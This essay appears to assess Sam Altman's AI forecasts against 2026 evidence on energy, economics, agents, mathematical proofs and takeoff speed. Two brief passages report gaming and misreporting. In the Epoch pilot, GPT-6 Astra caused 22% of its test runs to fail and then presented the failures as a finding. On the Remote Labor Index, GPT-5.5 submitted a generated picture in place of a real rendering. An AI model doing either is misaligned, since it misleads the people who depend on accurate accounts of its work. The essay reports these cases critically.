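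| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 1.5 cents |
| One developer's day of coding agents | 2,150 | 22 cents |

The agent figures are uncertain because they come from two people's logs, and because nobody outside the AI companies knows how much energy a model uses when it rereads text it has already processed. Still, an agent task plausibly uses hundreds of times as much energy as a chat answer. If each of the thousand virtual co-workers in *Three Observations* used as much energy as one developer's agents use in a day, together they would use as much as 74 American households. That isn't negligible, but the electricity would cost about $215 a day, which is cheap for the work of a thousand engineers.

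A billion short chat answers a day take about 14 megawatts of continuous power. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each requested twenty short answers and ten agent tasks a day, their requests would take about 63 gigawatts, nearly as much as all the world's data centres are expected to use in 2026. Efficiency gains could reduce this considerably. Google cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold in a year. Even so, Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours is for a short chat answer, the kind of AI use that matters least to his forecast.

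### Could the cost of AI fall to the cost of power?

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs today. Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment and put its total cost at about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price of the buildings and machines spread over their working lives. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, assuming a price of 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour and equipment that runs at 71% of capacity. Hardware matters much more. The annual cost would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall to about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

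Everything else would have to become about thirteen times cheaper for electricity to make up even half the cost of running this data centre, and 120 times cheaper for it to make up 90%. Robots could help by doing the construction work, but a large part of the price of AI chips isn't labour. Nvidia, the main supplier, has recently kept roughly 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. Automating the factories wouldn't reduce that margin unless rivals could offer chips as good. Robots might also make power stations cheaper, in which case electricity and data centres would fall in price together. AI could then become very cheap without its cost ever converging on the cost of electricity.

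Even if convergence were complete, with chips, buildings and staff all free, the cost of running the data centre would fall only about fourteenfold. By Roodman and Bye's measure, better models and hardware have recently delivered a similar gain in a single year. Convergence would be a one-time gain, and any further fall would have to come from cheaper electricity or from models that do more with each watt-hour.

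Cheaper electricity by itself would save AI companies very little. Altman, an investor in the fusion company Helion, wrote in a 2022 post that its goal was electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the data centre in Epoch's model would save about 6% of its annual costs. AI companies need more power sooner than they can get it. Ostrovsky reports that they have struggled to connect to the grid and have turned to their own gas turbines, and argues that companies able to afford the chips can usually afford the power. So new energy sources would help AI mainly by letting companies build more of it.

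### "Too cheap to meter"

Altman's phrase for the result, "intelligence too cheap to meter", echoes a 1954 speech by Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity at home too cheap to meter. He also predicted effortless travel, much longer lives and an end to famine. People have argued since about whether he meant ordinary nuclear power or fusion, but the phrase came to be associated with nuclear power, which never got nearly that cheap.

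Uranium is a minor cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the money goes on building the plant and paying interest during construction, so cheap fuel never made nuclear power cheap. This matters for Altman's argument because data centres have the same cost structure. Electricity is a minor part of their cost, so cheap electricity alone would not make computing cheap.

In one sense, though, AI is already too cheap to meter. A service can fit that description even if it costs money to provide, as long as measuring each customer's use isn't worth the trouble. Home internet often works this way, and so does the free version of ChatGPT, within limits. More than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky. But developers still pay for every token, and agents use so many tokens that companies have good reason to keep measuring use.

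### Robots that build robots, and a gigawatt a week

Altman's answer to expensive hardware is to have machines make it, because their numbers could compound. A million robots that doubled their number each year would become about a billion in ten years. But he doesn't say how long a doubling would take or how much of the work robots could do without people, and the argument depends on both. Even if robots did the steps that make up 95% of a robot's cost, and did them for free, the remaining 5% would keep the price at one twentieth of what it was. The slowest step would also limit how fast robots could be made. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so its output would soon limit production, even with a million robots mining ore. Since robots can't yet run a supply chain anywhere, relying on them to make the hardware is the most speculative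 part of the forecast.

In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman proposed a nearer-term version of the same ambition, a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week, or 52 gigawatts a year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, so the factory would match them in about seven months. Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme in the United States, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, whereas the factory would produce 9 gigawatts in nine weeks.

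The cost is as daunting as the engineering. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, which is a little over a gigawatt, needs $32 billion of construction and equipment and about two years to build. At that price, a gigawatt a week would cost around $1.5 trillion a year, about thirty times OpenAI's annualized revenue. At the usage Epoch assumes in its cost model, the data centres built each year would also draw about 42 gigawatts of power on average, or a third of what American industry used in 2025. Altman acknowledged that the factory would take years and need innovation "at every level of the stack", from chips to robotics. Unless construction becomes far cheaper, it's hard to see who would pay for it.

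Altman also wrote that with ten gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or provide a tutor for every student on Earth, and that a world short of compute would have to choose between them. These goals depend on compute to different degrees, which his comparison obscures. Tutoring mostly takes conversation, which AI can supply given enough compute. A cure for cancer also requires cells, animals, patients and years of follow-up, which ten more gigawatts can't provide.

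### Weak links

Economists have studied this problem for decades. Michael Kremer called his 1993 version the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* even though nearly every other part worked. Charles Jones later described economies as chains with weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), he, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones applied the idea to AI, arguing that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

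A simple formula captures the idea. Divide all work into tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't, and suppose that each kind is a poor substitute for the other. One standard way to write total output is

Y = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/B)

Here A is the amount of work done on the tasks AI can do, B is the amount done on the other tasks, and s is the share of spending that goes to AI's tasks at the start. A, B and output Y all start at 1. If A grows without limit while B stays at 1, s/A approaches zero and Y approaches 1/(1 − s).

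| Share of spending on tasks AI can do | Output if AI does 10 times as much | Output if AI does 100 times as much | Output if AI does unlimited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI could do half of all work, an infinite supply of it would only double output, and most of that gain would come from the first tenfold increase. The history of computing is at least consistent with this. Computing power has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, while American output per person has kept growing at roughly 2% a year.

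The formula also shows why robots matter to Altman's forecast. AI without robots leaves construction, farming, nursing and transport in B. Capable robots would move much of that work into A, and the table shows how much more output grows when the share rises from 50% to 99%. Including robots therefore makes his forecast more coherent than one based on cheap intelligence alone. The outcome could also be better than the formula allows if AI finds substitutes for what is scarce, for instance by simulating an experiment instead of running it. The disagreement is about how much AI can't replace and for how long.

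### Amodei's limiting factors

The most useful account of this comes from another optimist. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, less than three weeks after *The Intelligence Age*. Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or one more machine. Amodei asks the same about intelligence, and describes five things that can limit the benefit of having more of it:

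- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a certain rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Cleverer particle physicists can't do much without data from a larger accelerator.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable AI could predict them only slightly better than people do.
- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials, habits and simple reluctance to change.
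- Physical laws can't be broken. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei thinks these factors greatly limit what intelligence can do in the short run, but that AI can find ways around many of them over time. For example, it could design better instruments, or use cells in a dish for experiments that used to require live animals. He expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions hold it back.

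In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman hoped that a decade of research could be done in a year, or in a month. Amodei's estimate for biology matches the one-year figure. Doing it in a month would mean working at 120 times the normal speed, which Amodei's first limiting factor nearly rules out for any science that depends on living things. That speed is more plausible for research done entirely on computers.

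The experience of 2026 fits this division, as AI made its largest advances that year in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), a Chinese translation of his December podcast, Altman expects big progress in biology and medicine next, but admits that he has no strong intuition about how much the need for feedback from the physical world will slow it down. His forecast of abundance depends heavily on the answer. Drug trials show the difficulty, because designing a drug faster doesn't shorten the time it takes to test it in patients. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to create a drug for a progressive lung disease, and Sanders reports that in September 2026 the company announced the first dose in a trial of 320 patients over 52 weeks.

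Human attention is scarce even in mathematics. One of the podcast's hosts said that no human would write a proof of 250,000 pages. Reading one, at a page a minute for eight hours a day, would take about 520 days. Software can check whether such a proof is correct, a good example of AI getting around a bottleneck. But it can't understand the proof for people, and somebody still has to decide what to do with the result.

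Permits and regulation may be harder to get around. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm produces that podcast, argued in his newsletter that technology lowers prices every year in lightly regulated industries such as software and televisions, while education, health care and housing keep getting more expensive. He wrote that innovation in those industries is "virtually forbidden" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). But he puts too much of the blame on regulation. Teaching and nursing also take about as many hours of labour as they used to, and wages have risen. AI might cut those hours, but cheaper construction by robots won't end a housing shortage in a city that refuses to approve new homes.

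### What stays scarce, and what happens to GDP

Altman partly concedes the point when he expects land and luxury goods to become more expensive. Their prices would rise because people who save money on food, clothes and software will spend some of it competing for things nobody can make more of. Robots could build the house in his 2021 example for almost nothing, but a buyer without land might still be unable to afford a plot for it. Better production can't fix the scarcity of land in an attractive city, places at a famous university or a particular person's time. Abundance in Altman's sense could make almost everyone better fed, better informed and healthier while leaving many of them unable to live where they want.

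In the December 2026 podcast, Altman took the argument about prices further. Sanders quotes him as saying that AI is "massively deflationary", so society will get much richer even though "GDP may go down". The Chinese financial news service 新浪财经 (2026) reported that he also said GDP might be a terrible measure.

GDP adds up what people pay for goods and services, so a service can add less to GDP even as people use more of it. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 for a letter and an AI system then writes it for 3 cents. If people order a hundred times as many letters, spending on them drops from $300 to $3. Spending falls whenever the price falls by a larger factor than use grows. Statisticians try to correct for this by calculating real GDP, which adjusts for changes in prices. Real GDP should go up in this example, unless statisticians miss the fall in price, as they easily can with new or free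 products.

So far, spending on AI has risen even though its price has fallen steeply, because use has grown even faster. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year. Cheap AI also doesn't necessarily lower the general level of prices. People can put the money they save on legal letters into rent, and central banks can loosen their policy to keep inflation near its target. A large and lasting fall in total spending would also hurt AI companies, which have to pay for their data centres with the dollars their customers spend.

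The remark also makes Altman's forecast harder to test, because growth in GDP would fit his prediction that society gets richer and a fall would fit his prediction of deflation. A better measure would be how many hours an ordinary worker has to work to pay for a home, a course of medical treatment or a year at college. In 2021 Altman singled out the rising costs of housing, health care and education, which depend heavily on land, permits and other people's time.

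## Have the essays' dated predictions come true?

Altman attaches a year to only a few of his predictions. These are the most direct check on his judgement, and by December 2026 there is evidence on most of them. Some are almost certain to come true if read loosely. For example, he predicts "robots that can do tasks in the real world" for 2027, but robots have welded cars for decades. The table therefore gives a stricter test for each prediction.

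| Prediction | Date | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| People will "mostly spend their time in the same way" as in 2024 | 2025 | Daily routines change little |
| The first AI agents "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025 | Companies hand whole pieces of work to agents, and produce noticeably more or different things as a result |
| A software agent does most of an engineer's work on tasks "up to a couple of days long" | None ("eventually") | An agent usually completes tasks that take an engineer about 16 working hours |
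| Scientists are "two or three times more productive" with AI | Already true in June 2025 | In a controlled trial, scientists with AI finish in a half or a third of the time |
| "Systems that can figure out novel insights" | 2026 | AI supplies the main idea behind a result that experts wanted and accept |
| "Robots that can do tasks in the real world" | 2027 | General-purpose robots do varied, useful work outside the laboratory, with nobody steering them |
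| Superintelligence "in a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2032 | AI is far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work |
| One person can get "much more done" than in 2020 | 2030 | Output per worker rises well above its old trend |
| Everyone can accomplish more than today's "most impactful person", and command as much intellect as all humanity had in 2025 | 2035 | No clear test exists |

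The workforce prediction comes from *Reflections* and the others from the three essays. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman uses less certain wording for later dates, from "has seen" for agents to "may" for robots.

### Did agents join the workforce in 2025?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much freelance work AI agents could take over. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them through the platform Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it.

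The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, so agents can't have changed much of what most companies produced that year. Software was the exception, because programmers began to hand whole tasks to coding agents in 2025. The index contains relatively little programming. Altman's prediction was therefore right about programming but early for most other occupations.

Agents improved quickly after that. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

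Some of the gain came from running the models better. In the mid-2026 tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, a computer with more than thirty professional programs, and a second agent that criticized its work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The median project had cost $200 when a person did it, so an agent that spent the full $150 would save a client only $50.

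The failures also show why agents still need checking. One brief asked for a 3D model and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. To catch the fake picture, a judge had to open the 3D file and look at it, which an AI judge couldn't do reliably. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Even an agent that scores 41.3% fails more often than it succeeds, and a client who can't tell which jobs it has failed has to pay someone who can. The index also leaves out physical work and projects that involve talking to the client, so its score isn't the share of jobs that AI could do.

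### Can agents handle tasks of a couple of days?

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures almost exactly what Altman described in *Three Observations*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% success rate on it. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. At an 80% success rate, it was only about 25 minutes.

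Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon had been doubling every four months. If both of GPT-5's figures grew at that pace, the best models of December 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks of about 37 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks of nearly seven hours. By this rough estimate, agents can now complete most tasks of the length Altman had in mind, two working days or about 16 hours, but they aren't yet dependable on tasks that take a full day.

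Direct measurements have become too uncertain to support many further conclusions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few left that could show its limits. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the full title of its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure".

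Two independent reanalyses help show which parts of the trend are solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. But the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimate of 37 hours could therefore be anywhere from 16 hours, or two working days, to 85 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

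Outside software, how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Altman's reservations have held up as well as his prediction. He wrote that the agent would need a lot of supervision and would be bad at some things. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found the same when it tested AI models on the research group's own work. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if it had come from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs couldn't return an answer, then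 reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. However, Epoch dropped one task from the test, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

### Did AI produce novel insights in 2026?

On a generous reading, this prediction was true before Altman made it. In May 2025, a month before *The Gentle Singularity*, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to multiply certain small grids of numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than a method that had stood since 1969. The results of 2026 also meet the stricter test, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is among the most important.

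The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles in which a player colours many points, and each rule links two points so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the rules from there. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours available, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which almost all the rules, but not all, can hold from one in which almost none can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

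Many other results depended on this conjecture. One concerns splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. The conjecture also implies similar limits for many other problems.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of a conjecture, with a version that can be verified in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. People had posed the question and produced partial results over two decades, but the AI supplied the argument. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI invented a completely new construction.

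OpenAI's AI also improved on the fast Fourier transform, the standard way of breaking a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n numbers, and the algorithm OpenAI published in October takes very slightly fewer. On 24 November the company proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the number of steps can be cut to about n times the square root of log n, but no further. Andreas Maier described the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026). For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. These formulas leave out constant factors, so the new method won't necessarily be faster in practice.

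In early November, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which is about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the system ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about random inputs. On most of those inputs, a quantum computer can't answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson, for whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

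Altman's prediction therefore came true on time and by a wide margin. It was also more accurate than his own company's forecast. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028.

In most of these successes, a computer can check the answer. Developers can train a model on such problems by rewarding correct solutions, which is much harder where success is vague or slow to appear. Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, but those are largely mathematical too. In METR's November update, by contrast, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence for Altman's hopes for medicine and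 materials, which depend on insights that somebody has to confirm in a laboratory.

### Are robots on course for 2027?

Robots already do a lot of work in the real world. Amazon put its millionth warehouse robot into service in mid-2025, and Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Each of these machines does one kind of job in a setting that engineers have prepared or mapped. The robots in Altman's essay would need to be far more versatile to run a whole supply chain.

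The most relevant progress in late 2026 is that general-purpose AI models have begun to control robots directly. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes material in which Anthropic showed robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. The model has also become much better at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. On RoboDojo, a test in which an AI controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models in the same setup and most systems built specifically for robots.

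This suggests that some of the versatility may come from general improvements in AI, without separate training for every task. But simulated robots don't wear out or break real objects, and a video of a robot opening a bottle doesn't show how often it fails. A useful robot has to work for months in somebody else's building, at a reasonable speed and cost. Altman said only that such robots "may" arrive in 2027. Some limited version probably will, but it would still be a long way from running a supply chain.

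### Are scientists two or three times more productive?

Altman's evidence here was what scientists had told him or his colleagues, but a METR trial published a month after the essay found that people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Reading, correcting and discarding the AI's suggestions took more time than the suggestions saved.

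The programmers thought they were about 1.5 times as fast with AI as they really were. If the scientists overestimated by as much, their "two or three times" would really be 1.3 to 2 times. This is only an illustration, because the trial involved software rather than science, and the participants were experts in code that the AI of early 2025 handled badly.

When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, AI seemed to help. Programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with it and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers had stopped submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

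METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The study was a small pilot with a single task, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. But if Opus 4.6 also sped up the work, the total gain from AI on this task was more than 1.8-fold, close to Altman's range a year and a half after he gave it.

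Staff at AI companies report larger gains. Heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain and a mean of more than threefold. wunan, a writer on the forum LessWrong, doubted these figures because of METR's first trial. METR (2026) criticized another staff survey, in an Anthropic risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR later examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

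Altman's figure was probably too high for most scientists in June 2025. By late 2026 it is believable for computer-based research that uses the best models. None of these trials involved laboratory scientists, whose experiments still take as long as before.

### How far off is superintelligence?

It is too early to call the "few thousand days" forecast in *The Intelligence Age* right or wrong. By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed since Altman published the essay, and the thousandth day is 20 June 2027. "A few" usually means at least two or three, and the two-thousandth and three-thousandth days fall on 16 March 2030 and 10 December 2032.

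Altman's prediction can still be compared with what other well-placed people now expect, although they mostly forecast AGI, an earlier stage. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, a more demanding definition than Altman's. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, before 2028, according to Digg (2026).

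If Hassabis is right, AGI arrives between late 2028 and late 2029. Superintelligence would then have at most about a year and a half to arrive by Altman's 2,000th day, or three to four years to arrive by the 3,000th. In 2024 "a few thousand days" sounded extravagant to many readers, but it now fits the views of the people running a rival company. But Hassabis and Legg aren't independent judges, because they founded the same company and, like Altman, benefit when investors and recruits believe that AGI is near.

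The abilities of current models are mixed evidence for Altman's forecast of superintelligence. They have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they can't yet replace an ordinary employee at Epoch. Superintelligence requires AI to be far better than people at almost everything, so the date it arrives depends more on AI's weakest skills than on its strongest. The date also depends on what people decide. If the leading companies adopted the limits that Altman called for in November 2026, his forecast would be less likely to come true on time.

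### Forecasts about machines and forecasts about people

Altman has predicted AI's capabilities well. He was right about software agents and, if anything, too cautious about mathematics, though he expected agents in most jobs too soon and probably exaggerated the gains to scientists. He had an advantage because he could see OpenAI's unreleased models and research trends.

That advantage doesn't extend to his forecasts about society, such as how well people will adapt and what new policies they will choose. These depend on voters, employers and governments, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is no evidence about how they will behave. Most of these forecasts also have no date, so nobody can yet say they have failed.

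The exception is his prediction that people would mostly spend 2025 as they had spent 2024. That was plainly true for most people, even though hundreds of millions used ChatGPT every week. But the best agent in 2025 could complete only one freelance project in forty, so the year was easy to adapt to. We can learn little from it about how people will manage when agents can complete half of those projects or nearly all of them.

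## Why does Altman expect a smooth transition, and does the argument hold?

Altman's argument for a gentle singularity takes up only a few lines of the June 2025 essay and leaves some steps unstated. AI has improved exponentially for years, and he expects that to continue. People compare what they have with what they had recently, so an ability that amazes them one year is ordinary the next. If AI keeps improving at the same exponential rate and people's expectations rise just as fast, next year's progress should surprise them about as much as last year's did. The singularity then "happens bit by bit", and living through it feels "impressive but manageable".

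Altman asks readers to compare how a prediction of something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how those five years actually went. He is right that the prediction would have sounded wild and that most people's lives carried on much as before. But his argument works only if the coming years follow the same kind of curve as the past ones.

### Two curves that look alike at first

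An exponential curve has the form

x = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here x is the level of ability, x₀ is its starting level, t is time and d is the constant doubling time. Ten doublings from now the level will be about a thousand times today's, and ten doublings ago it was about a thousandth of today's. The same is true at every point, so the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Someone who compares each year with the one before would find no year more dramatic than any other, so Altman's reasoning is sound for this curve.

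Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate of growth rises along with the level. The simplest version is

dx/dt = k·x², which gives x = 1 / (k(T − t))

Here k is a constant and T is a date that depends on k and the starting level. The doubling time is (T − t)/2, or half the time left. With eight years left, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, the third takes one and the fourth takes six months. Mathematically, x becomes infinite in year eight. In reality some shortage would end the growth first, though perhaps only after x had become enormous.

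The table compares two curves that both start at 1 and double in four years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 7.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 7.9 | 3.9 | 80 |

For the first four years, the hyperbolic curve is slightly behind the other. Both would feel equally calm to anyone living through those years, so the calm would not help them predict year seven. The hyperbolic curve also has no jumps or corners before year eight, so Altman's phrase "one smooth curve" describes it just as well.

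Researchers were arguing about the speed of takeoff long before ChatGPT. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that an AI able to improve itself might leap ahead within weeks or hours. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) for a gradual takeoff, which he defined as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If the hyperbolic column above were world output, it would meet this definition, because it doubles over the first four years and doesn't double within one year until the seventh. So a takeoff can be smooth, and even "slow" in the sense used in this debate, but still leave people very little time at the end.

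Altman gave a better reason to expect a slow takeoff in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He wrote that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, and that an early arrival made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less spare hardware on which AGI could suddenly expand. This argument has weakened since, because AI companies have been building data centres as fast as they can. A system that learned to do AI research today could run on far more chips than one that learned in 2023.

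### The essay's own reasons to expect a bend

In the same essay, Altman predicts progress faster than a steady exponential. He writes that the rate of technological progress "will keep accelerating". That could happen even with a constant doubling time, since each doubling adds more than the last. But he also hopes for a decade of research in a year or a month, which would be 10 or 120 times the normal speed. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If progress became 10 times as fast, that length would double every twelve days, and at 120 times as fast it would double every day.

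For comparison, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes even a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress as unprecedented. Such an increase would mean that every year brought an advance as large as the one from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

Altman makes the faster research conditional ("if we can"). He admits that the rate of progress would then "obviously be quite different", and uses the same words about robots that build robots. He never explains how such a period would feel like the one before it.

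Altman uses the word "larval" because AI helps people improve AI but doesn't yet do the whole job alone. Growth could accelerate well before AI can do that, because a tool that makes researchers faster already helps them build the next tool. This is the fastest of the essay's three feedback loops, since researchers can start using a better model as soon as they have trained it. The loop in which AI revenue pays for data centres is slower, because a large site takes about two years to build. The robot loop hasn't started. Whether the transition is gentle therefore depends mostly on the research loop.

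A more general equation shows what has to be true of that loop:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here c is a constant. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if p is above 1, each takes less time, as on the hyperbolic curve. The value of p depends on two opposing effects. Better AI makes research faster, but the easy discoveries run out and the remaining ones take more work. In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a formal model of whether the first effect could be strong enough to make the acceleration sustain itself. Altman's smooth exponential requires the two effects to balance almost exactly, and he gives no reason why they should.

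### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, the Associated Press reported (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

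The measure behind this is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

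Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The findings also apply to well-specified tasks with clear answers, and may not extend to messier work. But Anthropic's public statements had pointed to a smaller effect. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document implied a factor of 1.97.

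A twofold gain in overall progress implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. To find better algorithms they also need to run experiments, which take computing power that AI can't conjure up. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery without more computing power takes four times the labour. A simplified version of her reasoning is

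S = (g₁ + g₂·√u) / (g₁ + g₂)

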